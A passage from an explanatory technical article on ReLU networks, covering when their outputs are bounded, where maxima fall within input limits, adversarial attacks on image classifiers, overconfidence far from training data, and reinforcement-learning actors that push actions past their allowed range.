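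In a network with one hidden layer, we can multiply each unit's input weights by the absolute value of its output weight, so that every unit contributes either +ReLU(w·x) or −ReLU(w·x). Let Z⁺ be the set of all points obtained by picking one point on the line segment from the origin to w for each unit with a plus sign, and adding them. Such a sum of line segments is called a zonotope. Z⁻ is built the same way from the units with a minus sign. In any direction d, Z⁺ extends as far as the sum of ReLU(w·d) over its units, because the farthest point uses the full segment when w·d is positive and the origin otherwise. The end slope f₀(d) is therefore how far Z⁺ extends in direction d minus how far Z⁻ does. The network is bounded above exactly when this slope is never positive, which is the case exactly when Z⁺ fits inside Z⁻.

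For g, both zonotopes are rectangles.

| | x1 side | x2 side |
|---|---|---|
| Z⁺ | from 0 to 1 | from 0 to 0.05 |
| Z⁻ | from 0 to 2 | from −0.05 to 0 |

Z⁺ fits inside Z⁻ along x1 but extends 0.05 beyond it along x2, and this excess equals the end slope in the direction (0, 1). Adding a unit −0.1·ReLU(x2) would extend Z⁻ up to 0.1 along x2 and make the network bounded above.

Deciding whether a ReLU network is bounded above is intractable in the worst case when the network has many inputs and units. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a bias-free network with one hidden layer has a positive output anywhere. NP-complete means that a proposed answer is quick to check, but that a fast method of finding answers would also solve every other problem whose answers are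 quick to check, and no such method is known. Without biases, the network's output along any ray from the origin is proportional to the distance from the origin, so the network is unbounded above exactly when it has a positive output somewhere.

The proof translates a problem about graphs into a network. Take a set of nodes joined by edges with positive or negative weights, and ask whether some division of the nodes into two groups gives a positive total weight for the edges between the groups. The network has one input per node and adds up weight × |x_i − x_j| over all edges. With three nodes A, B and C and weights 2 for AB, −1 for AC and −3 for BC, it is

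2·|x_A − x_B| − |x_A − x_C| − 3·|x_B − x_C|.

Separating A from the other two gives a total of 2 − 1 = 1, which is also the network's output at (1, 0, 0). Separating B gives −1 and separating C gives −4. The output at any other input is a sum of these totals, weighted by the gaps between the nodes' values. At (5, 2, 0), A is 3 above B and B is 2 above C, so the output is 3·1 + 2·(−4) = −5. The network therefore has a rising direction exactly when some division has a positive total. The number of possible divisions grows from three with three nodes to about 560 trillion with 50.

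*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much easier the problem becomes when the network has few inputs. The obvious method lists every linear region and solves a linear program on each one, which means maximizing a linear function under linear constraints. For a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of n units each, this takes about n^(L·d) steps, times a factor that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. With one hidden layer of 100 units, n^(L·d) is 10,000 for two inputs and 10^20 for ten.

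The 2026 paper proves that, under the exponential time hypothesis, the exponent must grow in proportion to d for any method, so no method can do much better. The hypothesis is a standard conjecture that deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied takes time exponential in its number of variables. The bound holds even if all biases are zero, so it also applies to boundedness.

Not all of the paper's hardness results carry over to boundedness. If the number of layers can grow, deciding whether a network with biases has a positive output is hard even with one input. Deciding boundedness with one input is easy at any depth, because there are only two directions to check and each takes one evaluation of f₀. With two inputs and growing depth, deciding boundedness is also hard. The paper proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether such a network takes every real value, which happens exactly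 when it rises without bound in one direction and falls without bound in another. A fast test for boundedness, applied to f and then to −f, would answer that question.

These are worst-case results about networks built to encode graphs or logical formulas, and a particular trained network may be much easier to check. Finding one rising direction proves that the network has no maximum, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it has a maximum. Random sampling in particular can miss a rare direction, as it did in the network of Ebrahim and colleagues.

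A network's maximum can be hard to find even when the network is known to be bounded. In another construction from the 2026 paper, the network is a sum of narrow spikes, and all of its end slopes are zero. It has one input for each of k colours, and the value of each input selects a node of that colour in a graph. The output gains 1 for each input that sits exactly on a node, and 1 for each pair of selected nodes joined by an edge. For k = 10, the maximum is 55 if the graph has ten nodes, one of each colour, all joined to one another, and at most 54 otherwise. Finding such a group is a classic hard problem.

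Froese and colleagues show that even over a bounded set of inputs, it is hard to approximate the maximum to within any fixed factor. In their construction, it is hard to tell whether the maximum is zero or positive, and an estimate within any fixed factor of the true value would distinguish the two.

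## Where is the maximum when the inputs are bounded?

Most real inputs have limits. A pixel in an ordinary image ranges from 0 to 255, a motor has a largest torque in each direction, and a buyer has a budget. If each input has its own lower and upper limit, the allowed inputs form a box. A ReLU network is continuous, and a continuous function always reaches a maximum on a box that includes its edges. So even if the network's output would increase forever without the limits, it has a maximum in the box, though that maximum can be at the edge.

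### Corners of the linear pieces

The network's kinks cut the box into finitely many pieces with flat sides, and the output is linear on each piece. Because every piece is bounded, the walk from the boundedness proof can always continue until it reaches a corner. Each piece therefore has its highest output at one of its corners, and the highest of these corner outputs is the maximum over the box. Other inputs can tie with it if the output is constant around the maximum.

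With n inputs, a corner is a point where at least n independent walls meet. Each wall is either the limit of one input or the kink of one hidden unit. If k inputs are strictly inside their limits, the other n − k inputs account for only n − k of the walls, so at least k kinks must pass through the corner.

In a network with 1,000 inputs and 100 hidden units, there are at most 100 kinks, and each can keep at most one input away from its limits. Some maximum therefore has at least 900 inputs at their limits, whatever the weights are.

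On the box where x1 runs from 0 to 2 and x2 from −10 to 10, g has a kink at x1 = 1. The kink cuts the box into two rectangles, which have six distinct corners in total.

| | x1 = 0 | x1 = 1 | x1 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| x2 = −10 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The maximum is 1.5, at (x1, x2) = (1, 10). The value of x1 is strictly inside its limits, at the one kink where the function stops increasing in x1. No kink stops the increase in x2, so x2 is at its limit of 10, although the designer wanted x2 = 0.

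The size of the leftover slope affects the height of this maximum but not its location. A slope of 0.0001 instead of 0.05 would lower the maximum to 1.001, but it would still be at (1, 10). A slope of −0.05 would move it to (1, −10). Tightening the box helps. If x2 could only range from −0.1 to 0.1, as in the training examples, the best input would be (1, 0.1), which is nearly what the designer wanted.

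A shared budget, such as a limit on the sum of all inputs, adds one more constraint. With it, one input can lie strictly between its own limits at the maximum, even if the reward function has no kink there. For example, a buyer with a linear reward buys as much as allowed of the items with the best return per dollar, then spends the remaining money on part of one last item.

### Interior maxima and correct edge maxima

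For a maximum to lie at a corner of the linear regions inside the box, at least as many kinks as there are inputs must meet there, and the output must not rise in any direction from it. Adding −0.1·ReLU(x2) to g creates such a maximum. The slope in x2 becomes 0.05 when x2 < 0 and −0.05 when x2 > 0, so the kinks x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 meet at a peak of height 1 at (1, 0), which is the designer's optimum.

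Training can produce an interior optimum if the true function has one and the examples surround it. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, trained networks with five hidden layers of 25 units on a standard test function with several hills and valleys, over the box from −3 to 3 in both inputs. The function has its lowest value, about −6.55, near (0.23, −1.63) and stays close to zero along the edge of the box. A network that fits the function well over the whole box must have its minimum inside, where at least two of its 125 kinks meet.

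The examples for g, by contrast, covered only x2 between −0.1 and 0.1, a hundredth of its range in the box.

A maximum at a limit can also be correct. A motor that has to reach full speed as soon as possible should use its full torque, so a network that learns this correctly has its maximum at the limit. The network doesn't need an accurate slope, because any positive slope leads to the same choice. The location of a maximum therefore isn't enough to tell whether the network is wrong. Examples near the limit would help to determine this, as would testing the chosen input in the real world. The same ambiguity affects robots trained by reinforcement learning, because their actions are also bounded.

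### Where attacks on image classifiers end up

Researchers have studied maximization over a box most closely in attacks on image classifiers. The attacker may change each pixel value by at most a small amount ε and looks for the change that most increases the loss, which is −log of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. On each piece, this loss is convex, meaning that it never curves downward, but it isn't linear. A convex function on a flat-sided piece also has its highest value at a corner, so the corner argument and the count still hold.

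*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) works out the linear case. If the score is w·x and each input can change by at most ε, the score increases most when every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which puts the new input at a corner of the box. The increase is ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels and ε = 0.25 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the increase is 196 times the average size of a weight, although each pixel moves by at most a quarter of its range. This change raised the error rate of a linear classifier that distinguished threes from sevens from 1.6% to 99%.

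Deep networks are not linear across the whole box. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its attacked version lie in different linear regions, and that such attack directions cross more kinks than random directions do. But a kink keeps an input away from its limit only if the slope in that input changes sign there, not if it only gets steeper or gentler.

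The count doesn't settle this either, because large image networks have far more kinks than inputs. The number of inputs that end up at their limits has to be measured. The usual search method, projected gradient descent, computes the slope of the loss with respect to each input and moves that input by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. It moves any input that crosses its limit back to the limit.

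Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, ran this method until it converged on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with ε at 8 steps of the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The solutions were mostly at corners of the box, and the results on the larger ImageNet photographs were similar. The paper plots the CIFAR-10 distribution but gives no percentage.

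They also built an attack that tries only corners and doesn't use the network's weights. It fooled the CIFAR-10 network on 48.0% of images, against 47.2% for 20 steps of projected gradient descent, which uses the weights and can end anywhere in the box. Searching only the corners therefore did not weaken the attack on this network, which its developers had trained to resist attacks.

In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,000 successful attacks by AutoAttack, a standard set of attack methods, with ε at 4 steps. On CIFAR-10, 70% of the individual changes were exactly at the limit, compared with 42% on ImageNet. If the models were linear, all of the changes would be at the limit.

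Kinks may account for part of the gap, but these figures can't show how much. An attack succeeds as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label, so its solution need not be a maximum. A pixel that is already black also can't get darker, so it may change by less than ε even though it is at a limit of the allowed box.

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that when the attack fails on an image, the search often ends up cycling through the same few points. All the cycles they found were on the boundary of the box. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a point is on the boundary if even one input is at its limit. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and the chance that a random point in its box has every input less than 90% of the way from the center to its limit is only about 10^−141. Doldo and colleagues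 suspect that they saw no interior cycles because most of the volume is near the boundary.

One of their examples gives a better estimate of how many inputs are at their limits. In a two-point cycle on a CIFAR-10 network, the cosine similarity between the directions of successive steps settled near 0.7. Each direction is a list of +1s and −1s, so the cosine similarity is the share of entries that agree minus the share that differ. About 85% of the inputs were therefore pushed the same way at both points, and 15% were pushed in opposite ways. An input that is always pushed the same way keeps moving until it reaches its limit, so about 85% of the inputs were at their limits. For the other 15%, the slope changed sign between the two points. This is a single image, but it is consistent with most inputs being at their limits and a minority being held in place by kinks.

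### Exact solvers

Gradient-based searches, including attacks, find a high point without establishing that it is the highest. For small networks, exact solvers can prove that a point is the highest. Once we know which units are active, the network is linear, and maximizing it is a linear program that computers solve quickly. Huchette and colleagues explain that the whole problem can therefore be written as a mixed-integer linear program, which combines continuous variables with one on/off variable for each hidden unit.

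In g, the unit y = ReLU(x1 − 1) shows how this works. On the box, x1 − 1 lies between −1 and 1. With an on/off variable z that is either 0 or 1, four conditions describe the unit:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x1 − 1
- y ≤ z
- y ≤ x1 − 1 + (1 − z)

If z = 1, the second and fourth conditions force y = x1 − 1. If z = 0, the first and third force y = 0. The solver first lets every z take any value from 0 to 1, which gives an ordinary linear program whose maximum is at least as high as the true one. It then sets one z at a time to 0 or 1, which splits the problem into branches, and drops any branch whose upper bound is no higher than the best output found so far. When no branches remain, the best input found is proven to give the maximum output.

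Tighter bounds on each unit's input let the solver drop more of the search. The unit ReLU(x2) has an input between −10 and 10. At x2 = 0 its true output is 0, but with z = 0.5 the relaxed conditions allow an output of 5. If the solver had only the bounds −100 and 100, the conditions would allow 50. Such errors add up over the units, and Plate and colleagues point out that the bounds may grow exponentially with the number of layers. The method also needs a bounded input box to get finite bounds.

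Grimstad and Andersson (2019), in *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*, tested ways of tightening these bounds before the main search. In one test they planned oil production, with ten ReLU networks approximating the physics of flow in pipes. The solver found no feasible solution without the tighter bounds, but with them it quickly found a solution and proved it optimal.

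Solvers have improved since then, but Plate and colleagues still describe them in 2026 as limited to fairly small networks with no more than a few hidden layers. They therefore simplify the trained network before solving. They shift the biases of units that are almost always on or almost always off, so that these units never switch and need no on/off variable, and they merge units that behave nearly alike. In a model for planning aviation fuel production, with three embedded networks, this cut computing time by 40% to 50%, and the solutions were within 1% of the reference. However, the solver's proof then applies to the simplified network rather than the original.

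### Local search

*Optimizing Objective Functions from Trained ReLU Neural Networks via Sampling* (Perakis and Tsiourvas, 2022) describes a method that saves time by not proving that the maximum it finds is global. The method starts at a random input, solves the linear program for that input's piece and moves to the best corner. It then solves a small mixed-integer program over all the pieces that touch this corner, and repeats this until no neighbouring piece contains a higher value.

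They compared the local search with four exact formulations, giving each formulation one hour, on networks with 100 units per layer and inputs between 0 and 1. With one hidden layer, the best exact formulation came within 1% of the local search at every input size. With two layers, it fell behind as the number of inputs grew.

| Inputs (two hidden layers) | Highest output, best exact formulation | Highest output, local search |
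|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.85 |
| 500 | 4.77 | 5.03 |
| 1,000 | 6.09 | 7.50 |

Perakis and Tsiourvas report the values of these optima but not how many inputs were at their limits. Counting kinks gives a partial answer. Two layers of 100 units have at most 200 kinks, so a network with 1,000 inputs has a maximum at which at least 800 inputs are exactly 0 or 1.

Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, tested much larger networks, with up to 1,000 inputs and eight hidden layers of 10,000 units each. Solving even one linear program per piece is slow at that size, so their method takes plain gradient steps, moves back into the box when a step leaves it, and restarts near the best input found so far when progress stalls. In two-hour runs, an older method that solves one linear program per piece did best on the smallest networks,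 and the gradient methods did best on the deep ones. Despite the titles of both papers, the test networks had random, untrained weights, so the results show how the algorithms scale but not where training puts a maximum.

The two kinds of step also behave differently on g. From (0.5, 3), solving the linear program for that piece moves the search straight to (1, 10). The piece beyond x1 = 1 has the same best corner, so the search stops there. Gradient steps of 0.1 times the slope bring x1 to its kink in five steps, but they move x2 by only 0.005 each time and need 1,400 steps to reach x2 = 10. An optimizer allowed few steps could stop long before that. The signed steps used in image attacks ignore the size of the slope, so steps of 0.1 would bring x2 to its limit in 70 steps.

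## Do classifiers become certain far from their training data?

Far from the data, a ReLU classifier's scores follow straight lines, like any other output of such a network. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, which cannot exceed 1 but can come arbitrarily close to it. Hein and colleagues proved that a classifier's confidence, the probability of its top class, approaches 1 along almost every ray from the origin.

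### Why one class wins

Past the last kink on a ray, the score of class k is a_k + s_k·t, where t is the distance along the ray. Suppose class 1 has the largest slope. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^(score of class 1) gives its probability as

1 / (1 + Σ e^(−(s_1 − s_k)·t − (a_1 − a_k))),

where the sum runs over the other classes k. Every s_1 − s_k is positive, so each exponential shrinks to zero as t grows, and the probability tends to 1. Like the sigmoid, it never reaches 1, so confidence has a supremum but no maximum.

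The argument fails if two classes share the largest slope. Hein and colleagues assume that no two class scores have the same gradient in any linear region. Two scores can then rise equally fast only in directions that lie on a hyperplane through the origin. Since there are finitely many regions and classes, there are finitely many such hyperplanes, and a randomly chosen direction misses all of them with probability 1.

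For example, if a classifier has two classes, "yes" with the score g from the first section and "no" with a constant score of 0, the probability of "yes" is σ(g).

| Direction of the ray from the origin | t = 10 | t = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | yes, 62% | yes, 99.3% | yes, 100% |
| (1, 0) | no, 99.97% | no, over 99.99% | no, 100% |
| (−1, 0) | 50% each | 50% each | 50% each |
| (0.05, 1) | yes, 73% | yes, 88% | yes, 88% |

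The designer's best input, (1, 0), gets only 73% confidence, while (0, 100) gets 99.3% because of the leftover slope of 0.05. The last two rows show the only two directions in which the classes tie, and even a slight tilt breaks the tie. In the direction (−1, 0.01), for instance, confidence reaches 99.9% at about t = 13,800. The theorem puts no limit on how far away that point may be.

A common remedy for overconfidence is to divide every score by a temperature T before applying the softmax. With T = 10, the gaps between the slopes become ten times smaller, but the same class still has the largest slope, so its probability still tends to 1. On the ray (0, 1), confidence reaches 99.9% at t = 1,381 instead of t = 138. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because these inputs have high confidence.

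Hein and colleagues conclude that no method that works on the classifier's output can recognize such inputs. This is right for the probabilities but too strong for the raw scores. The gap between the top two scores keeps growing along these rays, so it would eventually exceed a threshold set at the largest gap in the training data. That threshold would miss inputs with a gap of about 7, which is enough for 99.9% confidence between two classes and may be ordinary for familiar inputs.

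The theorem covers piecewise linear networks, and networks with layer normalization are not piecewise linear. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that very wide networks with at least one such layer have bounded outputs at any distance from the data. If a classifier's outputs are bounded, its confidence can't come arbitrarily close to 1.

### Moving a single input

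In many applications, only one input leaves its usual range, such as one laboratory value in a patient's record. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved in *Know Your Limits* that, under similar conditions on the slopes, increasing a single input also makes the classifier become certain of one class.

Parallel rays share their end slopes, so the winning class depends only on which input changes and in which direction. If the same input moved far enough in the same direction for every patient, all of them would get the same prediction, whatever the rest of their records contained, unless two classes tied in that direction. Ties occur when the boundary between two classes runs parallel to an axis. In the example above, the boundary to the left of x1 = 0 is the line x2 = 0, and moving along it never changes the probabilities. In a test on two interlocking crescents of points, Ulmer and Cinà found that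 the slopes violated their condition at about 6.3% of the points they plotted.

They also studied ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, and dropout, which averages over versions of one network with random units switched off. Far along an axis, each version becomes nearly certain of one class, so the average approaches a fixed value, which need not be close to 100%. Suppose five networks learn the designer's target, and random initialization gives three of them a leftover slope of 0.05 and two a slope of −0.05. In the direction (0, 1), the average probability of "yes" tends to 60%. The ensemble is somewhat uncertain there, but only because its members disagree, and its uncertainty no longer grows with distance. In the test, an ensemble whose training encouraged differences between members had fewer large areas of constant certainty than the others.

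Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to GELU networks. They do for a single network, because the end-slope formula also holds for GELU networks and the class with the largest end slope still ends up with the largest logit.

Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, found the effect in medical data when scan dates fell outside the training period. They trained a ReLU classifier on brain scans from 2005 to 2008 to distinguish healthy people, people with mild impairment and people with Alzheimer's disease. Its inputs were a 64-number summary of the scan and the scan's date. The average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy was 0.10 on test scans from the same years, 0.52 on returning participants' scans from 2016 to 2022, and 0.55 on their scans from 2023 onward, of which there were only 11. A Bayesian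 treatment of the last layer narrowed the last two gaps to 0.38 and 0.34.

The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy averaged over the three diagnoses, fell from 49% to 6%. A classifier that gave everyone the same diagnosis and was right for one person in ten would also score about 6%, so the result is consistent with the classifier giving nearly everyone the same diagnosis. The participants were also at least eight years older than in the training period, so the date was not the only change.

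### How far Hein and colleagues had to go

Hein and colleagues tested their theorem on four image collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). For each network they drew 10,000 images of uniform random noise and multiplied each one by an increasing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, which it did for every image.

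The scaled images are usually invalid, because their pixel values exceed the upper limit of 1. The team therefore also clipped them, replacing every value above 1 with 1, and measured the confidence again.

| Network trained on | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Pixel values that clipping sets to 1, at that factor | Clipped images with confidence above 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 33% | 98.7% |
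| SVHN | 28.1 | 96% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 88% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 90% | 99.8% |

The third column follows from the factor, since scaling by 28.1 pushes 96% of uniform values between 0 and 1 over the limit. The clipped SVHN image is therefore white except for a few darker specks, and the network still assigns it to a digit with near certainty. The theorem concerns unbounded inputs and doesn't predict this confidence, so it is an empirical finding about the edge of the box.

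A second experiment stayed inside the valid range from the start. The team smoothed noise images, which made them a little more like photographs, and then searched near each one for the image on which the classifier was most confident. The search used 200 steps of projected gradient descent and could change each pixel by at most 0.3.

| Network trained on | Confidence on its own test images | On noise | On worst-case noise |
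|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100% |

Averaged over many images, the networks were less confident about ordinary noise than about real images, but their confidence was still far above the 10% or 1% of a blind guess. On worst-case noise, average confidence rounded to 100% for all four. The networks had been trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that reduces overconfidence, so they were not unusually prone to overconfidence to begin with.

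### Training for low confidence

Hein and colleagues then tried to reduce this overconfidence through training. The simpler of their two methods fills half of each training batch with noise images and penalizes confidence on them. Their main method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), runs a 40-step search near each noise image for the image the classifier is most confident about, and penalizes confidence on that image. Neither method raised the error on real images by more than a percentage point.

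Training on plain noise reduced confidence on plain noise to chance level, but it helped little against the worst-case noise found by the search, except on MNIST. Average confidence on worst-case noise remained at 94.6% for SVHN and 98.5% for both CIFAR datasets, but dropped to 10.2% for MNIST. With ACET, it was 16.2% for MNIST, 10.1% for SVHN, 11.2% for CIFAR-10 and 1.3% for CIFAR-100.

ACET's effect on the scaling experiment varied by dataset. The median factor for 99.9% confidence rose to 3.0 × 10^15 from 1.5 on MNIST, to 49.8 from 28.1 on SVHN and to 45.3 from 8.1 on CIFAR-10, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. After clipping, the share of images with confidence above 95% fell to zero on MNIST and CIFAR-100 and to 3.4% on CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2% on SVHN. All these factors are finite, as the theorem requires, because training on examples in one part of the input space can move the point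 where confidence becomes extreme but can't remove it.

The benefit also depended on how much the unfamiliar images resembled the training noise. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers fell from 80.0% to 26.3%. Its average confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much like its own training images, stayed at 76.4%.

### Classifiers that measure distance

Some classifiers become less certain with distance by design. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each unit belongs to one training example x_l and outputs

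e^(−γ·‖x − x_l‖²).

Each unit's output is 1 at its example and falls toward zero as the input x moves away, at a rate set by γ. The score of each class is a weighted sum of these outputs. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, so the softmax gives each of the K classes a probability close to 1/K.

Hein and colleagues calculate how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example. For any two classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights over all units, and let A be the largest such sum. The gap between two class scores is then at most A·e^(−γr²). If that bound is at most log(1 + Kε), every probability lies within ε of 1/K, so it is enough that

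r² ≥ (1/γ)·log(A / log(1 + Kε)).

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, every probability is between 9% and 11% when the nearest example is at least 2.64 units away. Making the weights ten thousand times larger increases that distance only to 4.02. An RBF score that is positive anywhere also reaches its maximum at a finite input, because it approaches zero in every direction.

Hein and colleagues called it an open problem to find neural networks with a similar guarantee. One later approach keeps the ReLU network and measures how familiar its features are. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which predicts the responses of single cells, relies on a theorem that gives such a guarantee. A ReLU network turns the input into features, and a probability density over those features determines how much evidence supports a prediction. Along almost every ray, the features grow linearly. This growth makes a softmax classifier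 certain, but here it moves the features to where the density is close to zero, so the evidence tends to zero and the model becomes uncertain.

### Unfamiliar images often lower confidence

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions tend to drift toward a constant as inputs become less familiar. This constant is usually close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that guess is 10% for each class, and for a network trained on squared error it is the average label.

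They tested this on eight image and text datasets, with convolutional networks and transformers and three training losses. To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, they trained a separate small model to tell those inputs from the training data. The more easily it could do so, the closer the main network's predictions were to the constant guess. Some of the networks also predicted the spread of the possible answers, and the predicted spread grew with unfamiliarity, as the best constant guess requires. So the pattern does not simply reflect outputs shrinking toward zero.

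Kang and colleagues' explanation is that each layer of a trained network responds strongly to only a few combinations of its inputs, the ones that training made useful. Unfamiliar images produce fewer of these combinations, so the signal weakens from layer to layer until the biases, which don't depend on the input, determine most of the output. When they set the signal at a late layer to zero, the remaining output was close to the best constant guess.

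A weaker signal lowers confidence. Suppose a classifier with ten classes scores the correct class 8 above each of the others on a familiar image, which gives 99.7% confidence. If an unfamiliar image produces the same pattern at a quarter of the strength, the gap falls to 2 and the confidence to 45%.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) described the same weakening for image classifiers in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. They report that, across many datasets and networks, confidence alone separates familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 75% to 99%. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Methods built specifically for the task typically add only 1 to 5 points. Where confidence failed, it was mainly because the last layer represented some unfamiliar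 images much like familiar ones, and less because of extrapolation to extreme scores.

Drifting to a constant can be useful when a network predicts rewards. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer on CIFAR-10, with +1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The best constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. As they added noise to the images, the network's predictions approached these values, and a program that picked the answer with the highest predicted reward abstained more often. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data.

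### Scaling, corruption and search

The two sets of results concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues scaled images up, which strengthens the signal in every layer. Kang and colleagues rotated, blurred or replaced images within the normal pixel range, which usually weakens it. Their theoretical analysis assumes that every input has length at most 1 and that the hidden layers have no biases. Without those biases, multiplying the input by 10 also multiplies the signal by 10. If an unfamiliar image produced a tenth of the usual signal, multiplying it by 10 would therefore bring the signal to its usual strength, and a larger factor would exceed it.

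Rocha and colleagues also conclude that both results are correct in their own settings. They attribute the drift toward a constant partly to softmax outputs and normalization layers, which keep values bounded. Neither can be the whole explanation, because a classifier that is 99.9% certain also has bounded probabilities, and Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks without normalization.

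The drift toward the constant guess is typical, but it has exceptions even within the normal pixel range. Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits with the one-step signed-gradient attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. By Kang and colleagues' measure, the altered digits were less familiar than the originals, but they produced stronger signals throughout the network and moved its predictions away from the constant guess. Kang and colleagues suggest that the attack aligns the image with the network's weights.

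The team's other exception involved no attacker. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs predicted higher ages as the team added speckled noise, and its signal grew stronger. The team suspects the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Blurring the same photographs moved the predictions toward the constant guess, as usual.

Softmax confidence can work well on typical unfamiliar images and still fail in the worst case. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tests it on 14 image classifiers. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.890 for detecting unfamiliar photographs of house numbers, but only 0.370, 0.105 and 0.023 for detecting images that projected gradient descent had altered by at most 2, 4 or 8 steps of the 0-to-255 pixel scale. At 8 steps, an attacked image had higher confidence than a clean one in about 98% of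 pairs. Checking whether the decision stays the same under small changes to the image detected the attacks better, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.83, but the attacks in this test were not designed to defeat that check.

A search can also find images that classifiers label with high confidence without starting from a real photograph. *SPOOF* (2025), a study of simple pixel changes that fool classifiers, describes earlier work in which Nguyen and colleagues evolved abstract patterns that people could not recognize. Leading image classifiers of the time labelled these patterns with near-perfect confidence.

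An optimizer that can choose the input searches for exactly these exceptions, so a drift toward caution on average does little to stop it. Kang and colleagues tested their reward-predicting network under easier conditions, because the program chose only among eleven fixed answers and had no control over the image. They left open whether the drift also occurs in Q-learning, where a network's own predictions shape its later training targets.

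## Do policies trained on a learned value function go to the edge of the allowed actions?

In reinforcement learning with continuous actions, the actor searches for actions that increase the critic's output, which is the same kind of search as an attack on an image classifier. But the actor's choices can enter the critic's training targets and so change the critic, whereas an attack leaves the classifier unchanged.

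### Following the critic's slope

In a state s, the actor outputs an action a, and the critic outputs its estimate Q(s, a). Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing slopes in a network, gives the slope of Q with respect to each component of the action. Training then adjusts the actor's weights so that the action moves up this slope:

change in the weights ∝ (slope of Q with respect to a) × (slope of a with respect to the weights).

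This step keeps the critic's weights fixed and does not use the true reward, so the actor follows the critic's slope even when it is wrong. If g were the critic and x1 and x2 were two components of an action, the actor would settle near x1 = 1 and raise x2 at every update until training stopped.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) reports a policy that went past the edge of the allowed actions in a simulated robot soccer game. At each step, the agent chose to dash, turn, tackle or kick, and set one or two numbers for that action, such as a power from 0 to 100 or a direction from −180 to 180 degrees. The policy and value networks both used a variant of the ReLU with a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs, which is still piecewise linear. When nothing enforced the limits, the numbers passed them within a few hundred updates and, with further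 updates, headed for "astronomically large values".

### Three ways to enforce the limits

Hausknecht and Stone tried three remedies.

- Zeroing removes the slope when a number is already at its limit and the slope would push it further out.
- Squashing passes the actor's raw output z through tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and rescales the result to the allowed range.
- Inverting gradients multiplies the slope by the share of the range that is left in the direction of the push.

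If the allowed power p runs from 0 to 100 and the value increases with power, the multiplier in the last method is (100 − p)/100. It is 0.5 at p = 50, 0.1 at p = 90 and zero at p = 100. At p = 120 it is −0.2, so the update reduces the power.

They trained two agents with each remedy, for about 20,000 episodes of play per agent.

| Remedy | Agents that learned to score | Behaviour of the action numbers |
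|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0 of 2 | Still passed the limits, with a dash power of 120 |
| Squashing | 0 of 2 | Stuck at the limits |
| Inverting | 2 of 2 | Stayed within the limits, with a dash power of up to 98.8 |

Squashing failed because tanh is almost flat far from zero. The slope with respect to z, the policy's output before squashing, is the critic's slope times 1 − tanh²(z). That factor is 1 at z = 0, about 0.01 at z = 3 and about 0.000000008 at z = 10, so a large z barely changes even if the critic's slope reverses. The squashed agents repeated the same extreme action at every step.

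Zeroing an output's gradient blocks only direct changes to that output. Hausknecht and Stone suspect that updates meant for the other outputs changed the network in a way that raised the dash power. One of the two agents trained with zeroing also became unstable, with enormous Q-values.

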